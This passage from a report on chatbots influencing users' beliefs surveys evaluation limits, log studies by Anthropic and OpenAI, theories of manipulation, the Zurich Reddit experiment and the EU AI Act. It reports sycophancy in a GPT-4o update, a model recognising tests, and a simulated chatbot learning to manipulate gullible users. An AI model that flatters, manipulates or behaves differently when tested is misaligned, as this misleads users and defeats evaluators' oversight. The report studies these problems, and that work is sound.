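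| The app differs from the tested version | Shown for ChatGPT | Catch it, by testing the app |
| Failures are rare | Shown for dangerous instructions, plausible for beliefs | Catch more with larger tests and forecasts |
| The model recognises tests | Recognition shown, effect on influence only plausible | Catch more with realistic tests |
| A few users change a lot | Plausible | Catch some, with very large samples |
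| Vulnerable users are missing | Plausible, with support from simulations | Catch bad replies, but not measure changes in belief |
| Influence builds up over time | Shown for attitudes to the chatbot, plausible for other beliefs | Catch only what develops during the test |
| Someone changes the product after release | Shown by Grok | Nothing, unless the company tests again |
| People start using it differently | Reported by OpenAI | Little, except by guessing future uses |

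The GPT-4o update is the best example in favour of more testing, because OpenAI already knew about sycophancy and testing for it would have taken little effort compared with withdrawing the update. But the next problem may be one that nobody has identified yet. Expert testers can notice that something is odd without knowing what it is, so OpenAI's promise to let their judgement block a release, even when the figures look good, may be as valuable as the new tests.

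Realistic tests may be hard to write. Fortune (2025) reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed signs of recognising a test in about 13% of the transcripts from one automated assessment, especially when the scenarios were strange. Anthropic concluded that it needed more realistic scenarios. A plain question about a congestion charge is easier to make realistic than a mental-health crisis. In the system card for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI cautions that finding no failures in its alignment tests does not prove that the model is reliable everywhere.

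Slow effects are a more basic problem, because a test for a change that takes six months has to last six months. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o in less than a year, about ten weeks apart on average. At that pace, a company would replace each version long before a six-month test of it had finished. Companies could update less often, but they would then be slower to fix known problems.

If an effect occurs in only a few people, the product's own users may be the only group large enough to detect it in. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users in April 2025, so an A/B test on 1% of them would have included 5 million people. But a test of that size is already a small launch, and the people who receive the new version bear the risk. OpenAI has proposed an optional early-testing phase for some updates. Those who join would have agreed to take part, but volunteers who enjoy trying new software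 may not resemble the users most likely to be harmed.

A company can repeat its tests whenever it changes the model or the system prompt. Doing so wouldn't have stopped the change to Grok, which bypassed xAI's review. It also wouldn't show that people had started asking an unchanged chatbot about their marriages instead of their holidays.

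## How can influence on beliefs be detected after launch?

A company can search its chat logs for conversations that seem likely to mislead people, and both Anthropic and OpenAI have published results from such searches. The logs contain what the chatbot wrote and how users replied. To find out whether the chatbot changed anyone's beliefs, someone also has to ask users what they think and compare their answers with those of similar people who used a different version of the chatbot.

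### A search of 1.5 million Claude conversations

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, analysed 1.5 million randomly chosen conversations held on Claude.ai, Anthropic's consumer service, during one week in December 2025. They looked for signs that a user might come to believe something false, leave moral judgements to the chatbot, or let it make personal decisions that don't reflect the user's values.

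To protect users' privacy, Claude models rather than people read the conversations. Claude Haiku 4.5 first discarded those with little bearing on these risks, such as routine coding, and those in which the user had malicious aims. That left 110,233 conversations, about 7% of the total. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated each risk as none, mild, moderate or severe. For distorted beliefs, the risk might be mild if the chatbot leaves a mistaken statistic uncorrected. It is moderate if the chatbot supports a questionable belief, and severe if it confirms a delusion or invents information. Role-play didn't count, and the rating was lower if the user kept challenging the chatbot.

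These ratings measure the potential for distortion. A conversation counted as actual distortion only if it contained concrete evidence that the chatbot's messages had led the user to adopt a false belief or hold one more firmly. For example, "I'm convinced now" counted if the belief was false, but "That's interesting" did not. If the evidence was unclear, Opus had to label the conversation "unknown".

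The table gives each result as an approximate share of all conversations. The figures for moderate cases come from a chart in Anthropic's summary of the study.

| What the conversation might distort | Moderate potential | Severe potential | Signs of actual distortion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about the world | 0.41% | 0.076% | 0.048% |
| Moral judgements | 0.48% | 0.05% | None found |
| Actions | 0.88% | 0.017% | 0.018% |

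The researchers looked for actual belief distortion in all of the roughly 7,200 conversations that Opus had rated moderate or severe, and found signs of it in about 720, which is the 0.048%. The 0.076% covers only the severe conversations, about 1,140, so dividing 0.048% by 0.076% does not show that 63% of severe conversations distorted someone's beliefs. For actions, the same division would give more than 100%.

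Even the 10% figure (720 of 7,200) doesn't measure how often risky conversations change users' beliefs, because Opus could find signs only if the user mentioned them before the conversation ended. Opus would miss a user who quietly accepted a false claim and closed the window, but would count one who arrived with a false belief and thanked the chatbot for confirming it. The rule for moral judgements was stricter because the user had to adopt a judgement and later disown it, which may be why the researchers found no cases.

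### How far to trust the ratings

To check the ratings, one person labelled 50 conversations on seven scales, covering the three risks and four circumstances that might make them worse, such as dependence on the chatbot. Opus gave the same rating 74% of the time and was within one level 96% of the time. Errors of one level matter a great deal when cases are rare. If Opus wrongly rated one in ten moderate conversations as severe, those errors would make up 0.04% of all conversations, more than half of the 0.076% rated severe.

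In a separate test on 5,000 conversations, the first filter discarded about 12% of those that the full ratings would have placed at moderate or severe risk.

The researchers tested the check for actual distortion the least, because they had only a handful of clear examples. They argue that a check prone to false alarms would have flagged far more conversations. The low number of flags does show that false alarms are rare among all conversations, but many of the 720 flagged ones could still be mistakes. Sharma and colleagues think they have probably underestimated actual distortion, since much of it would leave no trace in the log. That is plausible, though false alarms would raise the estimate. The researchers also caution against treating any of the rates as precise.

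### Subjects, trends and approval

In the conversations that put users' beliefs at risk, Claude agreed too readily with users' suspicions more often than it invented facts, which it seldom did. These suspicions were most commonly about what another person thought or felt. Users typically asked for confirmation, got it and built on it, and in most cases the risk grew as the conversation went on.

Risk was highest in conversations about personal subjects. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle were rated moderate or severe for at least one kind of distortion (the chart in Anthropic's summary shows 9.5%). The rate was about 5% for health and for society and culture, and below 1% for software development, which accounted for about 40% of use. A company's overall rate therefore depends heavily on who its customers are, and would fall if more programmers signed up, even if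 the rate for conversations about relationships stayed the same.

Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations for only a limited time, so the researchers studied the trend in more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Between late 2024 and late 2025, the share with moderate or severe potential for distortion rose, most sharply around June 2025, though it stayed below 10%. The rise roughly coincided with the release of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4, but it took several months, and a change caused by the new models alone should have appeared more suddenly. The share also rose within the riskiest subjects, so a shift towards those subjects can't explain all of the increase.

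The risky share of rated conversations may have risen because users became more willing to discuss their problems, or because different people started leaving ratings. Better models could even have raised the share by making fewer simple mistakes. Suppose that 3 of every 100 rated conversations are risky and 40 are complaints about broken code. If improvements to the model eliminate 30 of those complaints, the risky share rises from 3% to 3 ÷ 70 ≈ 4.3%, although the number of risky conversations hasn't changed. Sharma and colleagues say they can't separate these explanations.

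Users gave a thumbs-up to risky conversations more often than to others. Approval fell below average when there were signs that a user had acted on Claude's words or adopted its moral judgement and then regretted it. For example, some people who had sent Claude's drafts to partners or relatives later told Claude "it wasn't me". But approval stayed above average when there were signs that a user actually held a false belief. Each rating applies to a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same user would have rated a more candid one.

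In post-training, developers use models that predict which answers people prefer. One test applied such a model to Claude's answers to 360 invented prompts, which were designed to get Claude to take over the user's judgement. Choosing the answers the model scored highest made little difference to how often Claude did so. This suggests that ordinary training neither strongly rewards nor corrects the behaviour.

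Given the approval figures, companies that rely on complaints are likely to miss cases where a chatbot has distorted a user's beliefs. A user may complain about a message she regrets sending to an ex-boyfriend, but if she has come to believe that her neighbours are spying on her, she may be grateful to the chatbot for taking her seriously.

OpenAI has tried a method with a similar weakness, described in *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026). AI models search ChatGPT conversations for users whose mood gets worse, then look for anything ChatGPT did to cause it. Such conversations were about twice as likely as others to contain a breach of the Model Spec. In one, a user who had just felt a strong earthquake asked where it was centred, and ChatGPT kept describing a different earthquake. The method can find problems that nobody thought to test for, but it would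 not detect Ruth's false belief about the congestion charge if she left the conversation in a good mood.

### OpenAI's figures on users at risk

In early 2025, OpenAI's investigators were searching for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation material, but not for psychological distress, according to Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*. That October, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gave these estimates:

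| Possible sign | Share of users in a week | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency related to psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users, so Platformer estimated the first group at 560,000 people. OpenAI gave no separate figure for delusions outside such an emergency.

The 0.07% from OpenAI and the 0.076% for Claude measure different things, and their similarity is a coincidence. OpenAI counted people who showed signs of illness, even if ChatGPT responded well, while Sharma and colleagues counted conversations in which Claude's own replies could distort someone's beliefs. A share of users can't be converted into a share of conversations without knowing how the cases are spread across conversations, because one person can have dozens in a week.

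Rare conditions are also hard to count. Suppose 7 users in 10,000 show signs of psychosis or mania, and a detector catches 80% of them but wrongly flags 0.05% of everyone else. It will flag about 5.6 real cases and 5 false ones per 10,000 users, so almost half of its flags will be wrong. OpenAI acknowledges this problem and says its estimates may change materially as its methods improve.

OpenAI also used real conversations to check whether an update to GPT-5 had worked. It estimated that replies falling short of its standards had become 65% less common in difficult mental-health conversations and about 80% less common in those involving emotional reliance. These figures don't measure how the replies affected users. Clinicians agreed with one another on whether a reply was acceptable only 71 to 77% of the time.

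OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) put weekly users at more than 900 million in February. At the October rates, about 630,000 of them would show possible signs of psychosis or mania and 1.35 million would show heightened attachment. Those rates may well have changed, because OpenAI has since replaced its models. In May, OpenAI described work to help ChatGPT recognise risks that become clear only over time. This work covers self-harm and harm to others, so it doesn't cover a belief that grows stranger over several weeks unless the belief points to one of those dangers.

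### What the logs leave out

Suppose Ruth tells her chatbot that the congestion charge is a cover for tracking drivers, the chatbot agrees, and she replies that she knew it all along. The chat log doesn't show how sure she was before the conversation, what she would have believed after a more careful answer, or whether she later laughed about the idea with a friend or joined a protest.

Collecting more conversations doesn't show how many users the chatbot persuaded, because the logs don't record what those users would have believed without it. Suppose 1,000 users end their conversations convinced that the charge is a cover for tracking. The chatbot persuaded 50 of them if 950 would have been convinced anyway, but 800 if only 200 would have been. The logs could be identical in both cases.

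Some influence doesn't show in what users write. If a chatbot gives a slanted answer and the user reads it without replying, the log contains the slant but no reaction. Sharma and colleagues also analysed each conversation separately, so they couldn't follow a belief that developed across many conversations. Linking each user's conversations would help with that, but it would reduce their privacy somewhat.

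### Keeping some users on the old model

The most direct method is to keep a random group of users on the old model after everyone else gets the new one. If the company surveys both groups' views before and after the update, the difference in how much those views changed estimates the update's effect. Keeping the group on the old model for six months can also reveal effects that take that long to develop.

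OpenAI's A/B test of the GPT-4o update had the same basic structure but measured what users liked instead of what they believed. Adding questions about beliefs would be fairly cheap for a company of that size. By the earlier calculation, detecting a 1-point effect takes about 3,500 people in each group. If 5% of those invited answer both surveys, the company would need to invite about 70,000 users per group.

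This design needs little private information. The company has to know which version each person used and how they answered, but nobody has to read their conversations. However, the company has to keep running the old model and withhold any improvements in the new one from some users. The earlier cautions about uneven dropout and a slant shared by both versions also apply here.

### Releasing an update in stages

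A company can instead give everyone the update, but in different places at different times. Suppose one region gets it in March and another in May. By the end of April, average support for congestion charges has risen from 50 to 54 in the first region and from 48 to 51 in the second. The estimated effect is

(54 − 50) − (51 − 48) = 1 point.

This comparison works only if support would otherwise have risen equally in both regions, and a local scandal could easily prevent that. Randomizing the release order across many regions makes the assumption safer. The rise in risky Claude conversations around June 2025 is hard to interpret partly because the study had no comparison group that received the new models later. The stages must also be far enough apart for the company to measure a gradual change. OpenAI released the GPT-4o update to everyone within two days, which is far too short.

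If the company announced the dates, outside researchers could in principle use ordinary opinion polls without any user data, but the effect would usually be too diluted to detect. If a fifth of the population uses the chatbot and its users move by 1 point, the regional average moves by 0.2 points. On a scale with an SD of 25, detecting that with separate polls before and after in each region would take about 490,000 people per poll. Researchers would do better to survey known users of the chatbot.

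### Linking surveys to conversations

With consent, researchers can link users' survey answers to their conversations to see what people believed beforehand, what the chatbot told them and what they believed afterwards. Researchers still need random assignment to establish whether the chatbot caused any change. Random assignment also lets them use the earlier exposure calculation to estimate the effect on people who encountered an argument.

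Velez and colleagues published a study of this kind, the eight-week experiment on basic income, but had to build their own chatbot service to do it. OpenAI's *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) presented research on ChatGPT itself, conducted with the MIT Media Lab, that included a controlled trial. The research dealt with users' emotional well-being, not their opinions about the world.

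A file that links someone's political views to her private conversations would be very damaging if it leaked. People who agree to take part may also be more trusting, or have less to hide, than those who refuse.

Good data may not lead to action. OpenAI's research with MIT led to a suggestion that ChatGPT encourage people in very long sessions to take a break. Some OpenAI employees thought the study was too small and not rigorous enough, and the idea stalled for months, according to MIT Media Lab's *What OpenAI did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*.

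### Asking the same questions every month

Outsiders can also monitor a chatbot by asking it the same questions at regular intervals, which requires no user data or inside access to the company. For example, an auditor could ask about congestion charges in many different wordings and record the share of answers that lean against the charges. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in that share from 50% to 60%, the auditor needs about 390 answers per check. A monthly check would miss a fault that lasts a few hours, as Grok's did in May 2025, but it could catch a change too subtle for users to notice.

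Published audits of this kind include repeated tests of GPT-5 by Kirgis and colleagues and tests of successive models by FAR.AI. Auditors should test the app as well as the API. Even in the app, a new account won't show how a chatbot responds to someone whose preferences it has stored for a year.

An audit measures a chatbot's answers, but not their effect on users' beliefs. Researchers could measure part of that effect by randomly assigning people to read either the old or the new answers, then asking for their views. Comparing the two groups would give an estimate of how persuasive the change is to people who read the answers, but it wouldn't show how many users ever see them.

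### What outsiders can get

Sharma and colleagues published their rating instructions, so other companies could apply them to their own chatbots. The results would be hard to compare, because each chatbot attracts different users. Researchers can also ask people to share their chat logs, but those who agree may have unusual experiences. OpenAI publishes aggregate data on how often people use ChatGPT and for what (*How ChatGPT adoption has expanded*, 2026). Researchers can use these data to help estimate how many people might encounter a slanted answer, but the data don't show whether it would persuade them.

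The most useful thing a company could share for an independent study of an update is which version each consenting user received. If the company assigned versions at random, researchers could then run the surveys themselves without seeing any conversations.

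## When is it wrong for a chatbot to change someone's mind?

Changing someone's mind can be wrong because of the method or because of the result. Most philosophers think manipulating people is usually wrong, even when it does them good. They disagree about what manipulation is. Many of their definitions depend on what the manipulator intends, so those definitions are hard to apply to a chatbot.

### Three accounts of manipulation

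A common definition of manipulation, influence that bypasses or impairs reasoning, is hard to make precise. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) points out that a literal reading covers little beyond hypnosis and subliminal messages, leaving out guilt trips and nagging, while a loose reading covers graphic warnings about smoking and dressing smartly for a job interview.

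In *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019) define manipulation as hidden influence. The manipulator intentionally exploits a weakness in someone's decision-making, in a way the person isn't aware of and couldn't easily discover. Lying is one method, but a manipulator can also play on someone's desires or fears without saying anything false. On this view, once people notice an influence, they can take it into account like any other.

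In *(Online) Manipulation*, Klenk objects to the view that manipulation has to be hidden, because some manipulation is obvious. In his example, Mike doesn't want his daughter Janice to visit New York, so he keeps telling her that her parents will be sick with fear. She can see what he is doing, but she feels guilty and cancels the trip. Susser and colleagues suspect that in such cases the manipulator tried to hide the strategy and failed, but Mike doesn't seem to be hiding anything. Klenk adds that whether Mike manipulated Janice should depend on what he did, but if manipulation has to be hidden, it depends on what she noticed.

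In *Manipulative Actions*, Noggle (1996) defines manipulation as an attempt to lead someone away from an ideal for their beliefs, desires or emotions. In his account, people's beliefs should be true and they should attend to the relevant ones, their desires should fit what they think they have most reason to do, and their emotions should suit the situation. Suppose Jack and Jill are deciding whose family to visit for the holidays, and Jack reminds Jill that she may lose her job so that she will be too anxious to argue. What he says is true, but he has made her dwell on something irrelevant to the decision.

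Noggle judges an attempt to influence someone by what the influencer believes is ideal. A racist who sincerely thinks fear is appropriate is therefore not manipulating people when he spreads fear, just as someone who repeats a falsehood in good faith is not lying. Noggle accepts this result and says we can condemn the racist for other reasons.

In Klenk's own account, *Rethinking Manipulation* (2024), a manipulator chooses whatever method works and is indifferent to whether it shows the other person what reasons she has. An honest persuader chooses a method because it will show her those reasons. A politician might give voters sound arguments only because she expects arguments to win the election. Klenk thinks she is still manipulating them, since she would drop the arguments if something else worked better. This indifference isn't always wrong, because parents of young children often have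 to choose what works.

### Can a system manipulate without intending to?

Noggle and Susser and colleagues all include intention in their definitions of manipulation. If a language model has no intentions, then by these definitions it can't manipulate Ruth, however it treats her, although someone could use it to manipulate her.

A definition of manipulation that ignores intention is too broad. *Can Machines Manipulate Us?* describes a person who triggers in a man called Daniel a sudden desire to get drunk and relive an old relationship. That person has bypassed Daniel's reasoning but has not manipulated him.

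Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, set out four criteria that a definition might use.

| Criterion | Question about a chatbot | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Incentive | Does training reward it for changing users? | It may not act on the incentive |
| Intent | Does it behave as if it were planning how its influence will serve an objective? | Researchers don't agree on how to measure this |
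| Covertness | Are users unaware of how it is trying to change them? | Asking people whether they noticed may prompt them to say yes |
| Harm | Are users worse off than they would have been otherwise? | People disagree about which changes are harmful |

A system can have intent in this sense without having a mind. One test is whether the system changes its behaviour when that behaviour is no longer rewarded. The chatbot that Williams and colleagues trained on simulated users' ratings came close to passing this test, because it encouraged harmful behaviour mainly in the few users who would reward it for doing so. Jones and Bergen call misleading output "strategic deception" when it depends on rewards or instructions in this way, rather than occurring by chance.

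El-Sayed and colleagues define manipulation without referring to intent. They call an output manipulative if it is likely to shape someone's beliefs, preferences or behaviour, does so by exploiting biases or misrepresenting information, and is likely to damage that person's decision-making. Developers can test for these things without determining the model's intent. But a definition without intent may also cover accidents. Carroll and colleagues give the example of a system that tries random actions during training and does something manipulative once.

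Another option is to judge the developer. Carroll and colleagues say that designers remain responsible for a system's safety, however unpredictable it becomes. They also cite the philosopher Marcia Baron, who argues that even a person can be manipulative just by pursuing a goal and being reckless about how they achieve it. For example, someone could call OpenAI negligent without deciding whether GPT-4o intended anything, because the company didn't test the model's April 2025 update for sycophancy, a risk its staff had already discussed.

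A careful developer can still release a model that misleads people. So it makes sense to judge whether a model needs fixing by its effect on users, and to consider how careful the developer was when deciding how much blame the developer deserves.

### Four cases

The accounts differ on four things that could happen to Ruth. She might agree to hear an accurate rebuttal of her theory that the congestion charge is a cover for tracking drivers. The chatbot might flatter her, and she might enjoy it. Its answers might lean against the charge although nobody chose that slant. Or the car-park chain might secretly tell its chatbot to bring up the charge's drawbacks.

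| Is it manipulation? | Hidden influence (Susser and colleagues) | Leading astray (Noggle) | Indifference (Klenk) | Likely effect (El-Sayed and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate rebuttal | No | No | Only if any effective method would have done | No |
| Enjoyable flattery | Only if intended and hidden | Only if the flatterer thinks it undeserved | Yes, if its purpose is to please her | Yes, if it is likely to distort her judgement |
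| Slant nobody chose | No | No | Depends on the cause | Yes, if it is likely to mislead her |
| Secret instruction | Yes, if it exploits a weakness | Only if the chain thinks it is misleading her | Yes, if the chain only wants what works | Yes, if it is likely to mislead her |

Klenk's account casts doubt even on the rebuttal. Costello and colleagues allowed one version of GPT-4o to lie, and it would argue for or against a conspiracy theory as instructed, which is a good example of indifference. So on this account, the same accurate rebuttal might be manipulative from that version and fair from the one told to be truthful. That is hard to accept if Ruth can check every claim, although she would have good reason to trust the truthful version more next time.

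Flattery is hard to classify because people can enjoy it for different reasons. Ruth might enjoy a compliment without believing it. But participants in the experiments by Cheng and colleagues rated sycophantic replies higher in quality, which suggests many mistook agreement for good advice.

The accounts differ most on slants that nobody chose. Klenk's later version replaces intention with function, so a video recommender can manipulate viewers if its function is to keep them watching. On that version, a slant could be manipulative if it arose because users rewarded it, but not if it came from an unlucky mix of training text. Ruth would read the same answer in both cases, which is a good reason to judge by effect as well, since much of the concern about chatbots is about effects that nobody planned.

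Noggle's account has difficulty with the secret instruction. If the chain sincerely believes that the charge will ruin the city and that its benefits are irrelevant, then by that account it is only giving Ruth bad advice. But she came to ask about parking and doesn't know that she is reading the chain's opinion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a version of the hidden-influence view that fits this case better, in which influence can be manipulative even if only the intention behind it is hidden.

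### How wrong is manipulation?

El-Sayed and colleagues argue that developers should pay more attention to process harm, the damage manipulation does to a person's ability to decide for herself. One reason is that people disagree less about process harm than about harmful outcomes. Advice to count calories, for example, may help one person reach a healthy weight and endanger another who is already underweight.

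Few philosophers think manipulation is wrong whatever the consequences. Most would allow an interrogator to manipulate a terrorist into revealing where a bomb is if that could save a city. A common view is that manipulation always counts against an action but that other considerations can outweigh it. On a weaker view, manipulation sometimes doesn't count against an action at all, for example when a footballer fools a defender.

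These views give different advice about a chatbot that exaggerates the danger of smoking to frighten a smoker into quitting. If manipulation always counts against an action, the company should use an honest method whenever one works as well. An honest method may often be available, since manipulative tactics made no clear difference in the policy experiments by Akbulut and colleagues. The choice may be harder on health, where the version of the chatbot told to use those tactics was more persuasive.

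Harm to the person can't be the only reason manipulation is wrong, because manipulating people for their own good still seems objectionable. Susser and colleagues think the deeper problem is a loss of autonomy, since manipulated people act for reasons they can't recognise. *Autonomy and online manipulation* replies that someone can be manipulated and remain fully autonomous, so researchers would need evidence that a technology reduces autonomy. Manipulation can even help someone stick to their own decision, for example if a friend uses guilt to stop a woman from returning to an abusive partner she has decided to leave. Even then, it would be better if the friend could help without manipulating her.

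### Can a chatbot be neutral, and should it be?

If Ruth asks whether the charge is a good idea, the chatbot has to mention either the cleaner air or the cost to drivers first. Such choices can matter. Some evidence suggests that patients are more likely to choose an operation when told that 90% of patients survive it than when told that 10% die, although the facts are the same. Some defenders of nudges, which are small changes in how a choice is presented, argue that if influence is unavoidable, choosing it deliberately isn't manipulative.

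A chatbot can't be perfectly neutral, but that doesn't justify slanting it deliberately. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of passengers on a crowded underground train, who can't avoid bumping into one another but aren't thereby entitled to push a rival for a job out of the door. Developers can also reduce accidental slants, for example by randomizing which side of an issue the chatbot presents first.

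Changing users' beliefs is sometimes desirable. Carroll and colleagues point out that software for choosing maths exercises would be useless if it didn't change what students believe.

A reasonable rule is to be accurate about facts and even-handed about values. The chatbot could tell Ruth how much similar charges have reduced traffic, then set out the case for and against making drivers pay for cleaner air. But people will disagree about which questions are factual and which values the chatbot should present. Comparing users' beliefs with what they would have believed without the chatbot doesn't avoid this problem. If they would have become more polarised without it, someone still has to decide whether making them less polarised is a harm or a benefit.

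### Influence that people like

Paternalism means overriding people's choices for their own good. If users enjoy a chatbot that agrees with them, making it more candid might seem paternalistic.

But someone who thinks she is getting an honest opinion hasn't chosen flattery. Carroll and colleagues call an influence persuasion when people know about it and accept it, and they hold that people can't consent to an influence they don't know about. In the shopping experiments, for example, a minority of people who had kept a book changed their minds when they learned it was sponsored.

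Carroll and colleagues suggest asking users in advance how they would like to be influenced, and afterwards whether they approve of the change. Later approval is weak evidence, because the influence may have produced it. In Anthropic's data, users gave above-average approval to conversations in which they seemed to have adopted a false belief. Companies also have a conflict of interest if users say they want to spend less time with the product.

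The objection that a chatbot is being paternalistic is stronger when someone knows what she is asking for. If Ruth wants only encouragement the night before an exam, refusing would be paternalistic and would need a good reason, such as a serious danger to her. But if she asks for support after shouting at her sister, the answer could also harm her sister, who never agreed to that, because agreeable chatbots made people less willing to apologise. A company that makes its chatbot more candid for the sister's sake isn't being paternalistic towards Ruth.

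### One system and millions of users

A friend who gives slanted advice affects a few people, while a chatbot can give the same slanted answer to millions. Akbulut and colleagues note that small harms to individuals may add up to a large harm to society. A shared source also stops errors from cancelling out. Suppose 1,000 people each ask a different friend about the charge, and each friend pushes them 5 points in one direction or the other at random. The average will typically move by only about

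5 ÷ √1,000 ≈ 0.16 points.

If they all ask one chatbot that pushes everyone 5 points in the same direction, the average moves by 5 points.

This overstates the problem if people use several chatbots with different slants. Jones and Bergen also suggest that AI-generated content for opposing sides might cancel out. It is also easier to correct one chatbot than 1,000 friends.

A company should take more care when its chatbot has more users, even though the number of users doesn't make Ruth's own conversation any more manipulative. Nobody expects a friend to test his advice on thousands of people, but a company with hundreds of millions of users can run such a test. A mistake it fails to look for will also affect far more people than a friend's would.

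### The Reddit experiment and the limits of research

Researchers at the University of Zurich ran the covert study, mentioned earlier, on Reddit's ChangeMyView forum. Over about four months, ending in early 2025, they used AI accounts to post more than 1,700 comments there. Some accounts used false identities, including those of a rape survivor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. In some cases, the researchers used AI to guess users' age, gender and politics from their earlier posts and tailor arguments accordingly. The users had not agreed to take part, and the forum banned undisclosed AI comments.

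The researchers argued that asking for consent would have made the study unrealistic, and said they had checked every comment for harm before posting it. The university's ethics committee had advised them to follow the forum's rules, but its advice wasn't binding. The forum's moderators made the study public in April 2025 and complained to the university, which gave the lead researcher a formal warning. The team decided not to publish its results.

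Checking comments for harm deals with possible outcomes, but much of the objection is to the method. Posing as a rape survivor deceives readers even if none of them changes their mind, and real survivors may reply with painful details of their own. Hiding a study does make it more realistic, since people may behave differently when they know they are in one. In a more acceptable compromise, Velez and colleagues hid the subject and direction of the persuasion, but their participants had joined knowing that the study might expose them to persuasive information.

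Consent doesn't make every experiment acceptable. Akbulut and colleagues argue that researchers can't justify causing real harm to participants, so their study used small stakes and invented products. Participants then watched a video explaining the deception and had to take a quiz on it. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) also warns against methods that could cause lasting harm, and uses short-term changes in belief as a substitute measure. Such studies are safer, but someone's choice between two invented supplements may be a poor guide to whether a chatbot could persuade them to stop taking prescribed medicine.

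Researchers can partly avoid this problem by removing a suspected harm instead of adding one. A company could randomly give some users a less sycophantic version of its existing chatbot, so nobody faces more sycophancy than before. But if early results showed the existing version was seriously harming people, the company would have to stop the experiment and give everyone the safer one.

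## What do laws and company rules require?

The European Union bans AI systems that manipulate people into decisions likely to cause significant harm. American laws deal mostly with children, misleading sales, and users at risk of suicide. China's internet regulator has proposed limits on emotional manipulation. Few of these rules apply to a chatbot that only changes what its users think. AI companies' own rules for their models go further, but they are mostly voluntary.

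### The European ban on manipulation

The EU's AI Act covers AI systems sold or used in the EU, wherever their makers are based. Article 5, which lists the banned practices, took effect on 2 February 2025. Two days later, the European Commission, the EU's executive body, adopted guidelines on what the bans mean. The guidelines aren't binding (Radel-Cormann, 2025, *Prohibited AI practices*), and the EU's Court of Justice has the final say on interpretation. Companies that break the bans face fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

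Article 5(1)(a) bans an AI system only if it meets every condition in the left-hand column below. The other columns apply those conditions to a sycophantic update like the one OpenAI made to GPT-4o in April 2025, and to the car-park chain that secretly tells its chatbot to bring up the drawbacks of Ruth's congestion charge.

| Condition | Sycophantic update | Secret instruction |
|---|---|---|
| A subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive technique | Arguable, since nobody planned the flattery | Probably, if the chatbot poses as neutral |
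| The aim or effect of substantially distorting behaviour | No aim, and nobody measured the effect | The aim may be there, but the effect is probably small |
| A decision the person would not otherwise have made | Likely for some users | Only if Ruth acts on her new opinion, for example by voting |
| Significant harm, or a reasonable likelihood of it | Possible for a few users | Unlikely |

The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* explains that the guidelines also require a plausible causal link between the technique, the changed behaviour and the harm.

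Under the guidelines, a system can break the ban even if its maker meant no harm, unless the manipulation was incidental and the company took appropriate steps to prevent and limit it. Withdrawing the update within days would help OpenAI's case, but the company hadn't tested for sycophancy. Legal commentators read this exception differently. The Future of Privacy Forum concludes that the ban applies even without any intention to manipulate, while Privacy World's *The European Commission's Guidance on Prohibited AI Practices* (2025) suggests that the exception may allow manipulation that isn't intended to harm.

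The harm condition is harder to meet. Under the guidelines, harm can be physical, psychological or financial, and whether it is significant depends partly on how severe, widespread and reversible it is. If a man stopped taking prescribed medicine because a chatbot praised the idea, the harm would probably be significant, but it wouldn't be if Ruth became slightly surer that she was right to shout at her sister. According to Arthur Cox's *The EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*, the guidelines give the example of a companion chatbot designed to be engaging but not manipulative, which the Commission considers unlikely to cause significant harm.

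It is also unclear how to judge whether rare harm is "reasonably likely." If an update seriously harmed 1 user in 100,000, the risk to any one user would be tiny, but 5,000 people would be harmed among 500 million users. The wording of the ban allows likelihood to be judged by either the risk to each user or the total number harmed.

The secret instruction is more clearly deliberate but less clearly harmful. If it leads Ruth to vote against the charge, she hasn't lost money or fallen ill. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that using personal profiles to target political messages could significantly affect citizens without causing significant harm as the Act defines it. The guidelines also treat a system that appeals to emotion as lawful if it is transparent and accurate. The chain's chatbot isn't transparent, but if everything it tells Ruth is true, a regulator would struggle to show that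 it had more than a minor influence on her. Even a false traffic statistic might not break the ban if the chatbot hallucinated it and the provider had warned users that this can happen.

Article 5(1)(b) bans systems that exploit weaknesses due to age, disability or a person's social or economic situation. The ban applies only if there is also distorted behaviour and significant harm. One example in the guidelines is a therapy chatbot that exploits people with cognitive disabilities to sell them expensive medical products. In the simulation by Williams and colleagues, a chatbot learned to manipulate users who were gullible or depended on it. Article 5(1)(b) covers those traits only if they stem from a listed cause, such as an illness that counts as a disability. Article 5(1)(a) could still apply in other cases.

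EU data protection law may be easier to use in some cases, because it requires companies to handle personal data fairly whether or not they cause significant harm. A company might break that rule if its chatbot used a stored note about Ruth's asthmatic son to pick the argument most likely to sway her.

The AI Act exempts research and testing before a product goes on sale, but not real-world tests. A company that tries a more flattering version of its chatbot on 1% of its users therefore can't rely on that exemption.

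The responsible regulator depends on who developed the chatbot's underlying model. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets out the Act as amended in July 2026. The amendments put the Commission's AI Office in sole charge of most chatbots whose maker also developed the model, such as ChatGPT and Claude. A national authority would normally handle the car-park chain's chatbot, because it runs on another company's model. The amendments also added bans to Article 5 from 2 December 2026, but the European Audiovisual Observatory's *The 2026 revision of the AI Act* shows that these concern sexual images made without consent and child abuse material.

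### What the Code of Practice requires

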